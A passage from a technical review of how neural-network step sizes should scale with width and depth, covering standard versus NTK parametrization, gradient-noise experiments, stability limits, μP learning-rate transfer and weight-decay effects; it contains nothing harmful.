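Two experimenters could each use one step size for every network, get identical results at width 100, and still have effective step sizes that differ by a factor of ten at width 1,000. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) gives the general rule that dividing every multiplier by k leaves training unchanged if the starting values are multiplied by k and the step size by k².

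The factor 1/n is exact only for layers whose number of inputs grows with the width. On MNIST, the first layer has 784 inputs at any width. According to *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025), an NTK step size η is exactly equivalent to a standard step size of η/784 for the first layer's weights, η/n for later layers' weights, and η for the thresholds, the constants that each unit adds to its sum. If an experimenter uses η/n throughout, the first layer of a network with 10,000 hidden units gets a step size about 13 times too small. At still larger widths, the first layer and the thresholds hardly train.

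Unequal layer widths may also explain why accuracy sometimes differs between the two parametrizations. Park and colleagues found that standard networks did better than NTK networks in their convolutional and residual families, but that the two did about equally well in fully connected networks whose hidden layers all had the same width. When the layers of a fully connected network differed in width, the standard parametrization did better if they narrowed towards the output, and the NTK parametrization did better if they widened. Sohl-Dickstein, Novak and colleagues (2020) searched 20 step sizes for each network on CIFAR-10 in *On the infinite width limit of neural networks with a standard parameterization*, and did not consistently reproduce the standard networks' advantage.

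### The width experiments

Park and colleagues trained three kinds of network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10:

- perceptrons, or fully connected networks, with one to three hidden layers of 128 to 1,024 units
- convolutional networks, the widest of which had six times as many channels per layer as the narrowest
- residual networks (ResNets), the widest of which had four times as many channels in most layers as the narrowest

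At each setting, they trained 20 networks from different starting weights, with a momentum of 0.9 and a constant step size. The main experiments left out weight decay, data augmentation and other regularizers, which would have needed tuning at every width. In the searches over batch size, each run lasted at least 120 epochs and 80,000 updates. They chose the setting with the highest average test accuracy at the end of training, regardless of how quickly the networks reached it. Choosing settings by test accuracy slightly inflates the reported accuracies.

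Park and colleagues searched for the best setting in two ways. One search fixed the step size and varied the batch size, and the other fixed the batch size and varied the step size. If test accuracy depends on the noise scale g = ηN/(B(1 − m)), both searches should find the same best value of g and the same peak accuracy. The two searches agreed closely in every NTK family without batch normalization. They also trained a perceptron with three hidden layers of 512 units at nine batch sizes and a range of step sizes, and found that its accuracy depended only on the noise scale.

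### The normalized noise scale

The noise scale g is not enough to compare networks of different widths, because the same random movement matters more when the weights are small. A movement of 0.01 is slight for a weight of 1 but large for a weight of 0.02. Park and colleagues reason from units. A gradient has units of loss divided by weight, and the step size times the gradient must give a change in weight, so the step size has units of weight² divided by loss. They therefore divide g by the variance of the starting weights, σ², and call the result the normalized noise scale:

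ḡ = g/σ²

Let the widening factor w be a network's width divided by the width of the base network in its family. In the standard parametrization, σ² = σ₀²/w, where σ₀² is a constant, so ḡ = gw/σ₀². In the NTK parametrization, the variance does not depend on width, so ḡ = g/σ₀². Dividing g by σ² also removes the ambiguity in the step size. If a network is made ten times wider, ḡ stays the same in the standard parametrization when the step size is divided by ten, and in the NTK parametrization when the step size is unchanged.

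Their main result is that without batch normalization, the best normalized noise scale is proportional to width. A network twice as wide does best with twice as much normalized noise. Substituting the definition of g shows what this means for the step size:

- **Standard:** ηNw/(B(1 − m)σ₀²) is proportional to w at the best setting. The factor w appears on both sides, so the best η/B is the same at every width.
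- **NTK:** ηN/(B(1 − m)σ₀²) is proportional to w at the best setting, so the best η/B is proportional to width.

So at a fixed batch size, the best step size should stay constant in the standard parametrization and double with each doubling of width in the NTK parametrization.

The evidence is stronger for NTK networks, where both searches gave a clear straight line for every combination of network and dataset. For standard networks, Park and colleagues tested five combinations and searched only over the batch size. The best batch size at a given step size did not change with width. If accuracy depends only on the ratio of step size to batch size, then the best step size at a given batch size does not change with width either.

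The pattern also appeared in standard ResNets trained with dropout, label smoothing and data augmentation together. With batch normalization, ResNets still followed the pattern, but it was much weaker in convolutional networks. Park and colleagues had no theory explaining why the best noise should be proportional to width.

### A stability limit that falls with width

A constant best step size is useful only while it is stable. Consider the last layer of a standard network, which adds up the outputs x₁, …, xₙ of n hidden units with weights v₁, …, vₙ to give a prediction f. Suppose that each xⱼ has a size of about 1, that only this layer trains, and that there is one training example with correct answer y and loss ½(f − y)². Then:

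1. The slope of the loss with respect to vⱼ is (f − y)xⱼ.
2. An update changes vⱼ by −η(f − y)xⱼ.
3. The changes in all n weights together change f by −η(f − y)(x₁² + … + xₙ²), which is about −ηn(f − y).
4. The error f − y is therefore multiplied by about 1 − ηn, and it grows if ηn is greater than 2.

The stability limit on the step size is about 2/n for a network of width n, or 0.02 at a width of 100 and 0.002 at a width of 1,000. The limit falls with width because a wider network has more weights, and their small changes all shift the prediction in the same direction. In the NTK parametrization, the multiplier cancels the factor n, so the limit stays near 2 at every width.

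In *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018) extended this to networks with any number of layers. They studied the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Hessian when a network trained with squared error fits its data exactly. In very wide networks with random weights, the matrix's largest eigenvalue is proportional to width and its average eigenvalue to 1/width. A wider network therefore has a flatter loss in most directions and a steeper one in a few. This supports Neal and colleagues' premise that networks of different sizes have different loss landscapes.

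The theorem assumes that the weights at the solution are distributed like random starting weights, which is not generally true after training. Karakida and colleagues still found that it predicted well which step sizes would make training fail on MNIST. The loss exploded above the predicted limit, which fell as the networks got wider.

Park and colleagues tested the limit on the step size by counting how many of 20 runs ended in a numerical error within 20 epochs. In ResNets and convolutional networks, runs began to fail at a step size that was roughly proportional to 1/width in the standard parametrization and constant across widths in the NTK parametrization. Perceptrons with 512 to 16,384 units per layer followed this pattern less closely.

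They ran into the limit in their main experiments too. They trained standard ResNets with widening factors of 2, 3 and 4 at a step size of 0.0025. At factors of 6 and 8, so many runs failed that they halved the step size to 0.00125. This didn't spoil the comparison because they were searching over batch sizes, and a smaller batch restores the ratio η/B.

| If the width increases tenfold | Standard | NTK |
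|---|---|---|
| Best step size at a given batch size | unchanged | 10 times larger |
| Largest stable step size | 10 times smaller | unchanged |

In both columns, the best step size moves closer to the stability limit by a factor of ten, and it eventually reaches the limit. Suppose the best ratio η/B in a standard network is 0.0001 and the stability limit is 10/n. With batches of 100, the best step size is 0.01, which is stable up to a width of 1,000. At a width of 10,000 the limit is 0.001, so the experimenter has to cut the batch to 10 to keep the best ratio. At a width of 100,000 the batch has to be a single example, the smallest possible.

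Park and colleagues call this the critical width. Beyond it, SGD cannot produce as much noise as the network needs, and they predict that test accuracy will stop improving with width without another regularizer. They did not train networks wide enough to check. When the batch size is fixed, the earlier crossing, at a width of 1,000 in the example, matters more. Beyond that width, a shared step size of 0.01 is unstable, and the best usable step size falls as width increases.

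Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Network Width on the Performance of Large-batch Training*, concluded that wider networks can use larger batches, which seems to contradict Park and colleagues' result. But Chen's group studied how large a batch can get before training slows down, and compared wide networks with deep ones, while Park and colleagues studied which batch size gives the best final accuracy. A wide network could train quickly with a large batch and still end up less accurate than it would have with a small one.

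### Wider networks gain by tolerating more noise

In all of Park and colleagues' experiments, wider networks reached higher test accuracy at their best settings. But at the same normalized noise scale, below the best value, networks of different widths had very similar accuracy, and the wider ones were not consistently more accurate. In a typical family of networks, accuracy rose slowly with noise up to the best value and then dropped quickly. A wider network's accuracy rose in much the same way but kept rising up to a higher noise scale before it dropped.

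This affects what a comparison of widths should hold constant. In an invented example, four networks have widths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 times a base width, and their best normalized noise scales are also 1, 2, 4 and 8. Each network's accuracy is 90% at a noise scale of 1 and rises by one percentage point each time the noise scale doubles, up to that network's best noise scale.

| Comparison | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 4 | Width 8 |
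|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each network tuned | 90% | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| Shared step size, standard (noise scale equals width) | 90% | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| Shared step size, NTK (noise scale of 1) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The last two rows both compare networks at a fixed step size, with the same batch size. Width appears to help in the first and to have no effect in the second. At a higher shared NTK step size, the narrow networks would be past their best noise scale, and width would seem to help far more than it does. So "use the same step size for every network" fully describes a control only if the experimenter also names the parametrization.

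Tuning shows how accurate a network of each width can be, but it does not separate the benefit of width from the benefit of the extra noise that a wider network can use. Measuring the effect of width alone would require holding ḡ constant, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that much of the advantage of wider networks would then disappear. This is compatible with the earlier calculation that a change in the tuned step size has no effect on total error, because that calculation applies to small changes in width, and their widest networks were four to eight times as wide as their narrowest.

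There are exceptions. Convolutional networks with batch normalization improved with width over a broad range of step sizes, so the advantage of wider networks did not depend on noise in the same way. In Neal and colleagues' experiments, variance fell with width even without batch noise. Park and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their finding may not hold for bias and variance separately.

More noise does not always help, either. In *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023) varied η/B and the scale of the network's output, training until the loss was exactly zero so that no run ended early. At one extreme of scale, the weights barely move and the network behaves almost like a linear model. In this regime, with 1,024 training images, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 did worse as noise increased, while a perceptron on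 MNIST did slightly worse at first and then improved just before training became unstable.

### Whether a fixed step size amounts to a tuned one

Neal and colleagues read Park and colleagues as showing that constant and optimal step sizes are equivalent if the networks are "not too big". This is a fair reading for standard networks at a fixed batch size, and Neal and colleagues' networks are standard because they use PyTorch's default starting weights. The same reading would be wrong for NTK networks of any width.

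This reading applies best to their full MNIST experiment, because Park and colleagues tested perceptrons with one hidden layer on the same dataset. It applies less well to CIFAR-10, where Park and colleagues used convolutional and residual networks, and to SVHN, which they did not use. Even if the best step size is constant across widths, the shared values, 0.1 and 0.005, may not have been the best ones. They could have been too small by the same factor at every width, which would distort the comparison less than a mismatch that changes with width.

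This is harder to reconcile with the experiment on 100 training examples, in which tuning removed the U-shaped variance curve. If the same step size were best at every width, tuning should have made little difference, unless the shared value of 0.01 was far from the best one at all widths. The discrepancy has at least two possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the networks were too wide. Whether a network is "not too big" may depend on its size relative to the number of training examples, and a given width is much larger relative to 100 examples than to 55,000. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) provides some evidence for this from a small regression experiment. The experiment used 500 training examples and networks with one hidden layer of 2 to 256,000 units, and multiplied a baseline step-size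 schedule by factors from 2/3 to 3/2. Below 500 hidden units, the test error hardly changed. Above 500, it differed noticeably at the larger step sizes, although the training error still went to zero. The experiment used only five datasets of one kind, and the match between 500 units and 500 examples could be a coincidence.

The other explanation is that Park and colleagues' rule, which they tested on at least 45,000 images, does not apply to so few images. Smith and Le's rule for adjusting the batch size to the training set size also held only above about 20,000 images. *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent* (2023) reports that η/B no longer governs training above a certain batch size, and that this batch size depends on the size of the training set.

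Sclocchi and colleagues found that the ratio η/B needed for noise to affect a trained network was proportional to P to the power −a, where P is the number of training examples. For perceptrons on MNIST, a was about 0.5 when the weights barely moved and about 0.7 when they moved a lot. If this scaling held from 50,000 examples down to 100, the required ratio would be roughly 20 to 80 times higher. This is a long extrapolation, and their networks had five hidden layers and a different loss. But it suggests that with 100 examples, a mismatch between step size and gradient noise is a less likely cause of the U-shaped curve than curvature or unfinished training.

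The work Neal and colleagues cite therefore gives some support for their shared step sizes on the full datasets, but it does not explain why they needed to tune the step size on their smallest dataset.

### Later measurements of the limit and the best step size

Later experiments have found a stability limit that falls with width, but often more slowly than 1/width. Iyer, Hanin and Rolnick (2022), in *Maximal Initial Learning Rates in Deep ReLU Networks*, looked for the largest constant step size at which a network could match a linear classifier within ten epochs. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this step size was proportional to (depth × width) to a power of about −0.7 when the network was much wider than deep. They trained the first layer at a hundredth of the step size because smaller networks otherwise departed from the pattern. The largest usable step size was always above 2 divided by the starting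 sharpness, which is possible because sharpness can drop steeply early in training.

Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, traced much of the disagreement to the loss function. With squared error, the gradient at the output is f − y, the prediction minus the target. If a large step makes f too big, the next gradient is bigger still, and training diverges. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, turns the outputs into probabilities between 0 and 1. Its gradient is the predicted probability minus the correct one, so its size never exceeds 1. The outputs can then grow with width without destabilizing the rest of the network, and the hidden layers determine the largest stable step size instead. Haas and colleagues proved that in very wide networks with at least two hidden layers, this maximum is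 proportional to 1/√n. With a single hidden layer, they predict that it does not fall as width increases.

They tested these predictions on perceptrons up to 16,384 units wide and found them surprisingly accurate. The table shows what each power law means for a hundredfold increase in width, for example from 100 to 10,000, at a fixed depth.

| Source and setting | Limit proportional to | Fall in the limit |
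|---|---|---|
| Karakida and colleagues, squared error | 1/n | 100 times |
| Iyer and colleagues, start of training | n to the power −0.7 | 25 times |
| Haas and colleagues, cross-entropy, several hidden layers | 1/√n | 10 times |
| Haas and colleagues, cross-entropy, one hidden layer | constant | none |

This complicates the stability results of Park and colleagues, whose networks were classifiers that output probabilities but seemed to follow 1/width. Their ResNets covered only a fourfold range of widths, over which the step size would fall fourfold under 1/width and twofold under 1/√width. Halving the step size for the two widest networks is compatible with either. The table also affects how to explain Neal and colleagues' U-shaped curve. Their networks had one hidden layer, so a falling stability limit could explain the curve if they trained with squared error, but probably not if they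 trained with cross-entropy.

The later results differ most from Park and colleagues' on the best step size. In Haas and colleagues' standard networks with several hidden layers, the best SGD step size usually followed the stability limit. It was roughly proportional to 1/√n with cross-entropy, in both perceptrons and language models, and to 1/n with squared error. Park and colleagues could hardly have missed a 1/√n trend, because it would have made the best normalized noise scale rise by a factor of 2.8 instead of 8 across their perceptrons' eightfold range of widths.

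A more likely reason is that the two groups meant different things by "best". Park and colleagues chose the setting with the highest test accuracy after very long training, while Haas and colleagues mostly compared training error or training loss. Smith, Elsen and De found with a wide ResNet that the best step size for training loss can be very different from the best for test accuracy. For fast progress on the training data, the best step size is often close to the largest stable one, which falls with width. If noise limits test accuracy, the best step size can stay the same as width grows, until the largest stable step size falls to that value.

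That cannot be the whole explanation, because the best step size also changes with width when researchers choose it on new data. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) reports final validation losses for a recent type of sequence model, and in the standard parametrization, the best peak step size for SGD differed across widths. These models had a different architecture and different data from Park and colleagues' networks, and their step size followed a schedule, whereas Park and colleagues kept theirs constant. Any of these differences could affect the result. Haas and colleagues conclude that in the standard parametrization, theory cannot predict with certainty how the best step size will change with width.

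## Scaling rules that keep the best step size constant across sizes

An experimenter can find the best step size on a small network, then use a rule to rescale it for each layer of a larger one. This method, called learning-rate transfer, is an alternative to sharing one step size across all networks or searching at every size. If a search takes 50 runs, transfer needs 50 runs on the small network and one on the large network, instead of 50 on the large network.

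The best-known rule is the maximal update parametrization (μP), which Yang and Hu introduced for SGD in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) extended it to Adam and used it to choose hyperparameters for large models by tuning small ones.

### One update in a two-layer network

*Tensor Programs V* illustrates the problem with a very simple network. It has one input x, n hidden units without a nonlinear function, and one output:

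f = (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ)x

Let x = 1, let the loss be ½(f − y)², and write e for the error f − y. The gradient is e·uⱼ for the output weight vⱼ and e·vⱼ for the input weight uⱼ. If the two layers have their own step sizes, η_v and η_u, one SGD update changes the output by about

−e · [η_v(u₁² + … + uₙ²) + η_u(v₁² + … + vₙ²)]

This leaves out a term that does not grow with n. In the standard parametrization, the input weights start with variance 1 and the output weights with variance 1/n, so the first sum is about n and the second about 1. As a result, no single step size suits both layers of a wide network. At a shared step size of 0.01 and a width of 100, the output layer contributes 1 to the bracket and the input layer 0.01. At a width of 10,000, the output layer contributes 100, and training diverges. Cutting the step size to 0.0001 brings the output layer's contribution back to 1, but the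 input layer contributes 0.0001 and hardly trains.

Under μP, each update must change every layer's outputs by an amount that does not depend on width, and by as much as possible without divergence. For SGD, this gives the following rules:

1. The hidden units should have a size of about 1, so the input weights keep a starting variance of 1.
2. All n changes to the output weights push the output in the same direction, so each change must be about 1/n. The output weights also start at about this size, with a variance of 1/n².
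3. The gradient of an output weight has a size of about 1, so the output layer needs a step size of η/n.
4. The gradient of an input weight is proportional to vⱼ, which is about 1/n, so the input layer needs a step size of ηn.

Each layer now contributes about η to the bracket at every width.

Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so every weight moves by roughly the step size however small its gradient is. The output layer still needs a step size of η/n, but the input layer needs only η because Adam already makes up for its small gradients.

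Deeper networks also have weights between hidden layers, which start with variance 1/n, as in the standard parametrization. Training changes these weights in a way that is correlated with their inputs, so the effects of the changes add up instead of largely cancelling, and each weight can change by only about 1/n.

| Weights | Starting variance | SGD step size | Adam step size |
|---|---|---|---|
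| Input to hidden | constant | ηn | η |
| Hidden to hidden | 1/n | η | η/n |
| Hidden to output | 1/n² | η/n | η/n |

In practice, experimenters replace n in the step sizes with n/n₀, where n₀ is a base width, and rescale the output layer's starting weights to match. A μP network is then identical to a standard one only at width n₀.

Yang and Hu originally wrote the rule for SGD with fixed multipliers, √n on the input weights and 1/√n on the output weights. A multiplier a has the same effect as multiplying the step size by a², so this version gives the step sizes in the table with a single η for every layer of every network. A μP comparison is therefore also a fixed-step comparison, but in a different parametrization.

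μP changes the networks as well as their step sizes. In the two-layer example, the starting output varies between random seeds with variance 1 at any width in the standard parametrization, but with variance 1/n under μP. An experimenter who repeated Neal and colleagues' measurements under μP would be studying a different family of networks, in which random starting weights may contribute less to the variance as width grows.

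### Tests and a proof for width

Yang, Hu and colleagues ran the test closest to Neal and colleagues' experiments. They used SGD to train fully connected networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, at widths from 256 to 8,192. In the standard parametrization, the step size with the lowest training loss fell by roughly a factor of ten from the narrowest network to the widest. This is between the 5.7-fold fall that a 1/√n trend would give over this range and the 32-fold fall of a 1/n trend. At the narrowest network's best step size, the widest network trained very poorly, if at all. Under μP the best step size was stable, and wider networks did at least as well as narrower ones at a given step size.

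Their larger tests used Adam on transformers. For a translation model with 40 million parameters, they compared trying five random settings on the model itself with trying 64 on a copy a quarter as wide and transferring the best. Both methods used the same amount of computation, and each search was repeated 25 times. The median BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with transfer. The gap was wider in unlucky searches, with 33.62 against 35.27 at the 25th percentile. When both methods tried the same number of settings, direct tuning was slightly better at first, so transfer helped mainly by reducing the computation needed for each trial.

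The largest test transferred settings from a 40-million-parameter model to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. The large model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. But the rerun used a different kind of attention by mistake, and lower numerical precision, so μP may not account for the whole difference.

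Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, proved that the best step size converges to a positive constant as width grows. The proof covers networks without nonlinear functions, trained by full-batch gradient descent on squared error, with the first and last layers frozen. After one update, the output is a polynomial in η. The coefficient of ηᵏ shrinks in proportion to n to the power −(k − 1)/2, so only the linear term survives in a very wide network. With a single training example, the output after one update approaches

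η · L · q · y

where L is the number of trained layers and q is the average squared input. This equals the correct answer y when η = 1/(Lq), whatever the width. At a finite width, the best step size differs from this value by at most about 1/√n, so a network a hundred times wider comes at least ten times closer.

For later updates, Hayou proved that the best step size converges as width grows, but not how fast, and had to assume that a single step size minimizes the loss of an infinitely wide network. In the standard parametrization, the best step size for the first update goes to zero instead. In simulations with ReLU units and Adam, the best step size also transferred across widths under μP, and the range of nearly optimal step sizes widened as training went on.

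The proof and the SGD test both concern training loss. *Tensor Programs V* argues that the same step size will suit test loss if overfitting is not the main problem, but warns that transfer may be insufficient when models are fine-tuned on small datasets. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained language models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update. When a run went through a small text dataset about seven times, training loss was lowest at a step size of 1.0, but validation loss was lowest at 0.1. On larger datasets, both losses were lowest at the same step size in 209 of 218 cases.

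### Other parametrizations can transfer too

μP depends on an assumption about alignment, which is how closely the changes in a layer's weights match the layer's inputs. A sum of n matching terms grows in proportion to n, while a sum of n unrelated terms grows only as √n. μP assumes that the changes match. If they do not, its step sizes for wide networks are too cautious.

In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), Everett, Xiao and colleagues worked out the largest stable step sizes for both extremes of alignment and tested them on tens of thousands of models with up to 26.8 billion parameters. For Adam in the standard parametrization, the step sizes of the hidden and output layers must fall as 1/n with full alignment, but only as 1/√n with no alignment. If a network becomes 16 times wider, these step sizes fall by a factor of 16 with full alignment and 4 with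 none.

Everett and colleagues tested four parametrizations with SGD, Adam and Adafactor, an optimizer that also scales each update to the size of the weights. Step sizes could transfer across model sizes under all four parametrizations if each type of layer had its own rule. With Adam, the best combination beat μP. It used the standard parametrization, with a step size that stayed constant for the input layer and scaled as 1/n for the rest. Each type of layer also needed a constant factor, which they tuned on small models and reused on large ones.

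Everett and colleagues also found a numerical problem with Adam, which adds a tiny constant, epsilon, to the gradient size it divides by. In some parametrizations, gradients shrink as width grows, and once they are small enough that epsilon matters, the updates become too small. After the researchers fixed this, parametrizations that are equivalent in theory performed very similarly. A poor choice of epsilon can therefore be mistaken for an effect of width.

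For SGD in the standard parametrization, the theory that assumes full alignment gives step sizes that scale with width n as 1/√n for the hidden layers and 1/n for the output layer, so one global step size cannot suit both. In *How Width Scaling Affects Neural Networks*, Haas (2025) found that this conflict is milder in practice. With cross-entropy loss, the best global step size falls much more slowly with width than infinite-width theory predicted, and the hidden layers still learn.

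According to the same thesis, μP needs an extra rule for sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that computes each gradient at slightly perturbed weights to find flatter minima. Haas proved that under μP with one global perturbation size, the method effectively perturbs only the last layer of a wide network. With a separate rule for each layer's perturbation, the best step size and the best perturbation size both transferred in fully connected networks, ResNets and vision transformers.

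### Weight decay and the later part of training

μP's assumption about alignment describes the start of training. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured how long it holds in LLaMA language models trained with AdamW. They write the effect of an update as

relative change in a layer's outputs = R × relative change in its weights

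where R is the alignment ratio. It compares how well the update matches the layer's inputs with how well the existing weights do. μP assumes that R grows as the square root of width. In a network 16 times wider, R should be 4 times larger, so the relative change in the weights should be 4 times smaller. Dividing Adam's step size by 16 achieves this at the start, because the starting weights are themselves 4 times smaller.

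In the experiments, R soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, the wide network needed the same relative change in its weights as the narrow one, so μP's smaller step size was too small by a factor of 4.

Weight decay can correct this. In the usual version of AdamW, each update multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the strength of the decay. The weights eventually reach a size where this shrinkage balances the growth caused by the rest of the update, and the relative change per update is then proportional to √(ηλ). The table shows what happens when a network becomes 16 times wider.

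| Rule | Step size | Weight decay | Later relative change in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay | η/16 | λ | 4 times smaller |
| Independent weight decay | η/16 | 16λ | unchanged |

In runs on 20 billion tokens (pieces of text) with models of up to a billion parameters, the best step size transferred well across model sizes with independent weight decay but poorly with standard weight decay. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP helps in practice mainly by keeping the updates of wide networks small at the start of training, much like a warm-up. They were able to largely replace it with a stronger explicit warm-up.

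They attribute the assumption's failure to batches that are large relative to the network's width. μP's theory takes the width to infinity while the batch size stays fixed, but language models are usually trained with large batches.

These results do not apply directly to the experiments of Neal and colleagues, who used SGD without weight decay. Kosson and colleagues also tested AdamW without weight decay, and transfer was between that of the two versions in the table. Without weight decay, the weights in layers whose outputs are normalized keep growing until their size is proportional to the step size. Each update is also proportional to the step size, so the relative change in the weights no longer depends on it.

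Weight decay also takes about 1/(ηλ) updates to have its full effect, which is 10,000 updates for η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1. When Seo and colleagues removed weight decay in runs of 2,000 updates, the loss changed by at most 0.4%, but they note that these runs were too short to test Kosson and colleagues' claim. A step size that transfers across network sizes in short runs may therefore not transfer in longer ones.

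### Depth

μP does not remove the effect of depth. Hayou's formula for the best first step, 1/(Lq), gives 1/3 for three trained layers and 1/27 for twenty-seven if q is 1. Jelassi and colleagues had already derived a steeper rule for plain ReLU networks, in which the step size is proportional to depth to the power −3/2.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, extended the −3/2 rule to convolutional networks, ResNets and transformers. They call these multi-path networks because signals can take several routes through them. They choose the step size at which the first update of gradient descent changes the units' inputs by a fixed average amount, and they measure depth according to the architecture. A layer of a plain network or a residual block adds one to the depth, and a transformer block adds two. Making a network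 four times deeper then divides the step size by eight. Step-size searches early in training confirmed this scaling in a variety of architectures.

If the rule held for Neal and colleagues' plain networks, the suitable step size would be a thousand times smaller at 200 layers than at 2. Using the same step size for every depth would then be much harder to defend than using the same one for every width. However, the derivation considers only the first update, and a step size that suits that update may not give the lowest final error.

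Another approach is to change the network so that the step size can stay the same across sizes. In a residual network, each of L blocks adds something to a running signal. Several researchers multiply each addition by L to the power −α. The sum of L unrelated additions grows as √L, so α must be at least ½ to stop the signal from growing with depth. If the additions all point the same way, their sum grows as L, which requires α = 1.

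Researchers disagree about which value of α gives transfer, as Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) describe in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*. Yang and colleagues prefer α = ½ because it lets different blocks learn different things, but they found no transfer when a block contains several layers of weights, as in a transformer. Dey and colleagues found transfer at α = 1 but not at ½. Their method, CompleteP, requires a stable start, updates as large as possible, and layers that do not behave as if the network were linear in their weights. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found transfer at both values.

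CompleteP's derivation applies to optimizers of the Adam family. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) derives similar rules for Scion, a relative of the Muon optimizer. Scion and Muon both normalize the update to a whole weight matrix instead of treating each weight separately. According to Pot and colleagues, the step size transfers across depth for any α from ½ to 1 if it is also multiplied by L^(α − 1), but only α = 1 keeps every layer learning fully. They observed transfer in a small language model, a vision transformer and a fully connected image network. Some of the disagreement over α may therefore come from the step-size rule that each group paired with it.

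CompleteP's constant step size is compatible with Wu and colleagues' −3/2 rule because the setups differ. Wu and colleagues analysed gradient descent and scaled the starting weights in residual blocks by 1/√L, whereas CompleteP was designed for Adam and multiplies the blocks' outputs by 1/L.

### Unusual architectures

Theory has not reliably predicted which new architectures allow transfer. The normalized transformer nGPT keeps its weights and internal signals at a fixed length, and some of its settings already scale with model size, but Shigida and colleagues found that its best step size still shifted with width and with the number of training tokens. They measured partial alignment, halfway between the extremes that Everett and colleagues analysed. They therefore made the hidden layers' step size proportional to width to the power −3/4, instead of μP's −1 for Adam, so a sixteenfold increase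 in width lowers the step size by a factor of 8 instead of 16. They also scaled it by the number of tokens to the power −1/3. With these changes, the step size transferred across width, depth and training length, and its transfer across width was somewhat better than with μP.

Seo and colleagues found the opposite in hybrids of the transformer and the state-space model, which processes a sequence by updating a fixed-size memory. State-space models do not meet the conditions of μP's theory, and other researchers had derived special rules for them. But with AdamW, the best step size transferred well under ordinary μP and not under the special rules. In seven architectures at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024, the best step size was always 1.0 under μP, while under the standard parametrization it shifted in all seven. The search tried step sizes about a factor of three apart, so it could have missed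 smaller shifts.

The hybrids also failed the coordinate check, the usual test of whether μP is implemented correctly. The test involves training networks of several widths for a few updates and measuring whether their internal signals stay about the same size. Every parametrization failed it, including the one whose best step size transferred across sizes. Seo and colleagues credit Adam's normalization of each weight's gradient with balancing the different parts of the network, so the result may not hold for SGD.

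In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) used μP's rules for Adam to train networks to predict the probabilities of particle interactions. In a fully connected network, the best step size in short runs was about 0.001 at every size. Transfer failed in a specialized transformer, where they saw "a clear instability" when they used the transferred step size in large networks. They suspect a part of the network that learns a separate frame of reference for each particle, or the modified attention mechanism, but did not isolate the cause.

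This makes Bahl and colleagues' comparison of the two architectures harder to interpret. The transformer had no significant advantage over the simpler network, which they attributed to poorly chosen settings. They searched over step size and regularization for each amount of training data, but the search helped only slightly.

### μP against a fitted formula

An experimenter can also measure the best step size at several small network sizes and extrapolate to larger ones, instead of deriving a rule. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, January 2026) compared this approach with μP on language models trained with AdamW. The models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

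For the fitted approach, they trained models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters at up to seven step sizes. They fitted a curve to the validation losses at each size and extrapolated to longer runs. For N parameters and D training tokens, this gave

best step size = 38.46 × N^(−0.2219) × D^(−0.3509)

The best step size falls by 40% when the number of parameters grows tenfold, and by 55% when the amount of data grows tenfold. Experimenters who train larger models on more data therefore have to adjust the step size for both changes.

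The transfer approach used a search over step sizes and starting weights on a model with 2 billion parameters, along with μP and added rules for weight decay and training length. Each approach was then used to train models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At both sizes, the model with the fitted step size scored higher on multiple-choice tests in English and Chinese than the model trained by the transfer approach.

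The experiment compared two complete procedures, which also differed in their starting weights and in how many model sizes they used. It shows that μP transfer can perform worse than a well-tuned global step size, but not which part of the transfer procedure caused this.

Zhou and colleagues also searched for a separate step size for each of four parts of the network. This gave no noticeable improvement over the single global step size, and the two loss curves were nearly identical when they trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 120 billion tokens. As further evidence that no part was learning too slowly, they point out that AdamW's updates were about the same size in every layer. This evidence is weak because Adam equalizes the size of updates by design, while μP concerns the effect of updates on each layer's outputs.

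Zhou and colleagues' result, which suggests that one global step size is enough, conflicts with two earlier ones. Everett and colleagues found that separate step sizes for each type of layer improved on a global one. In *Tensor Programs V*, a standard transformer of width 8,192, trained with Adam at its best global step size, still had a higher training loss than the μP version. If the earlier results apply, tuning only a global step size for each network makes wide networks look worse than they could be. Zhou and colleagues trained for much longer, which might explain the difference, since Kosson and colleagues found that μP's scaling matters mainly at the start of training.

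### When a transferred step size can replace a tuned one

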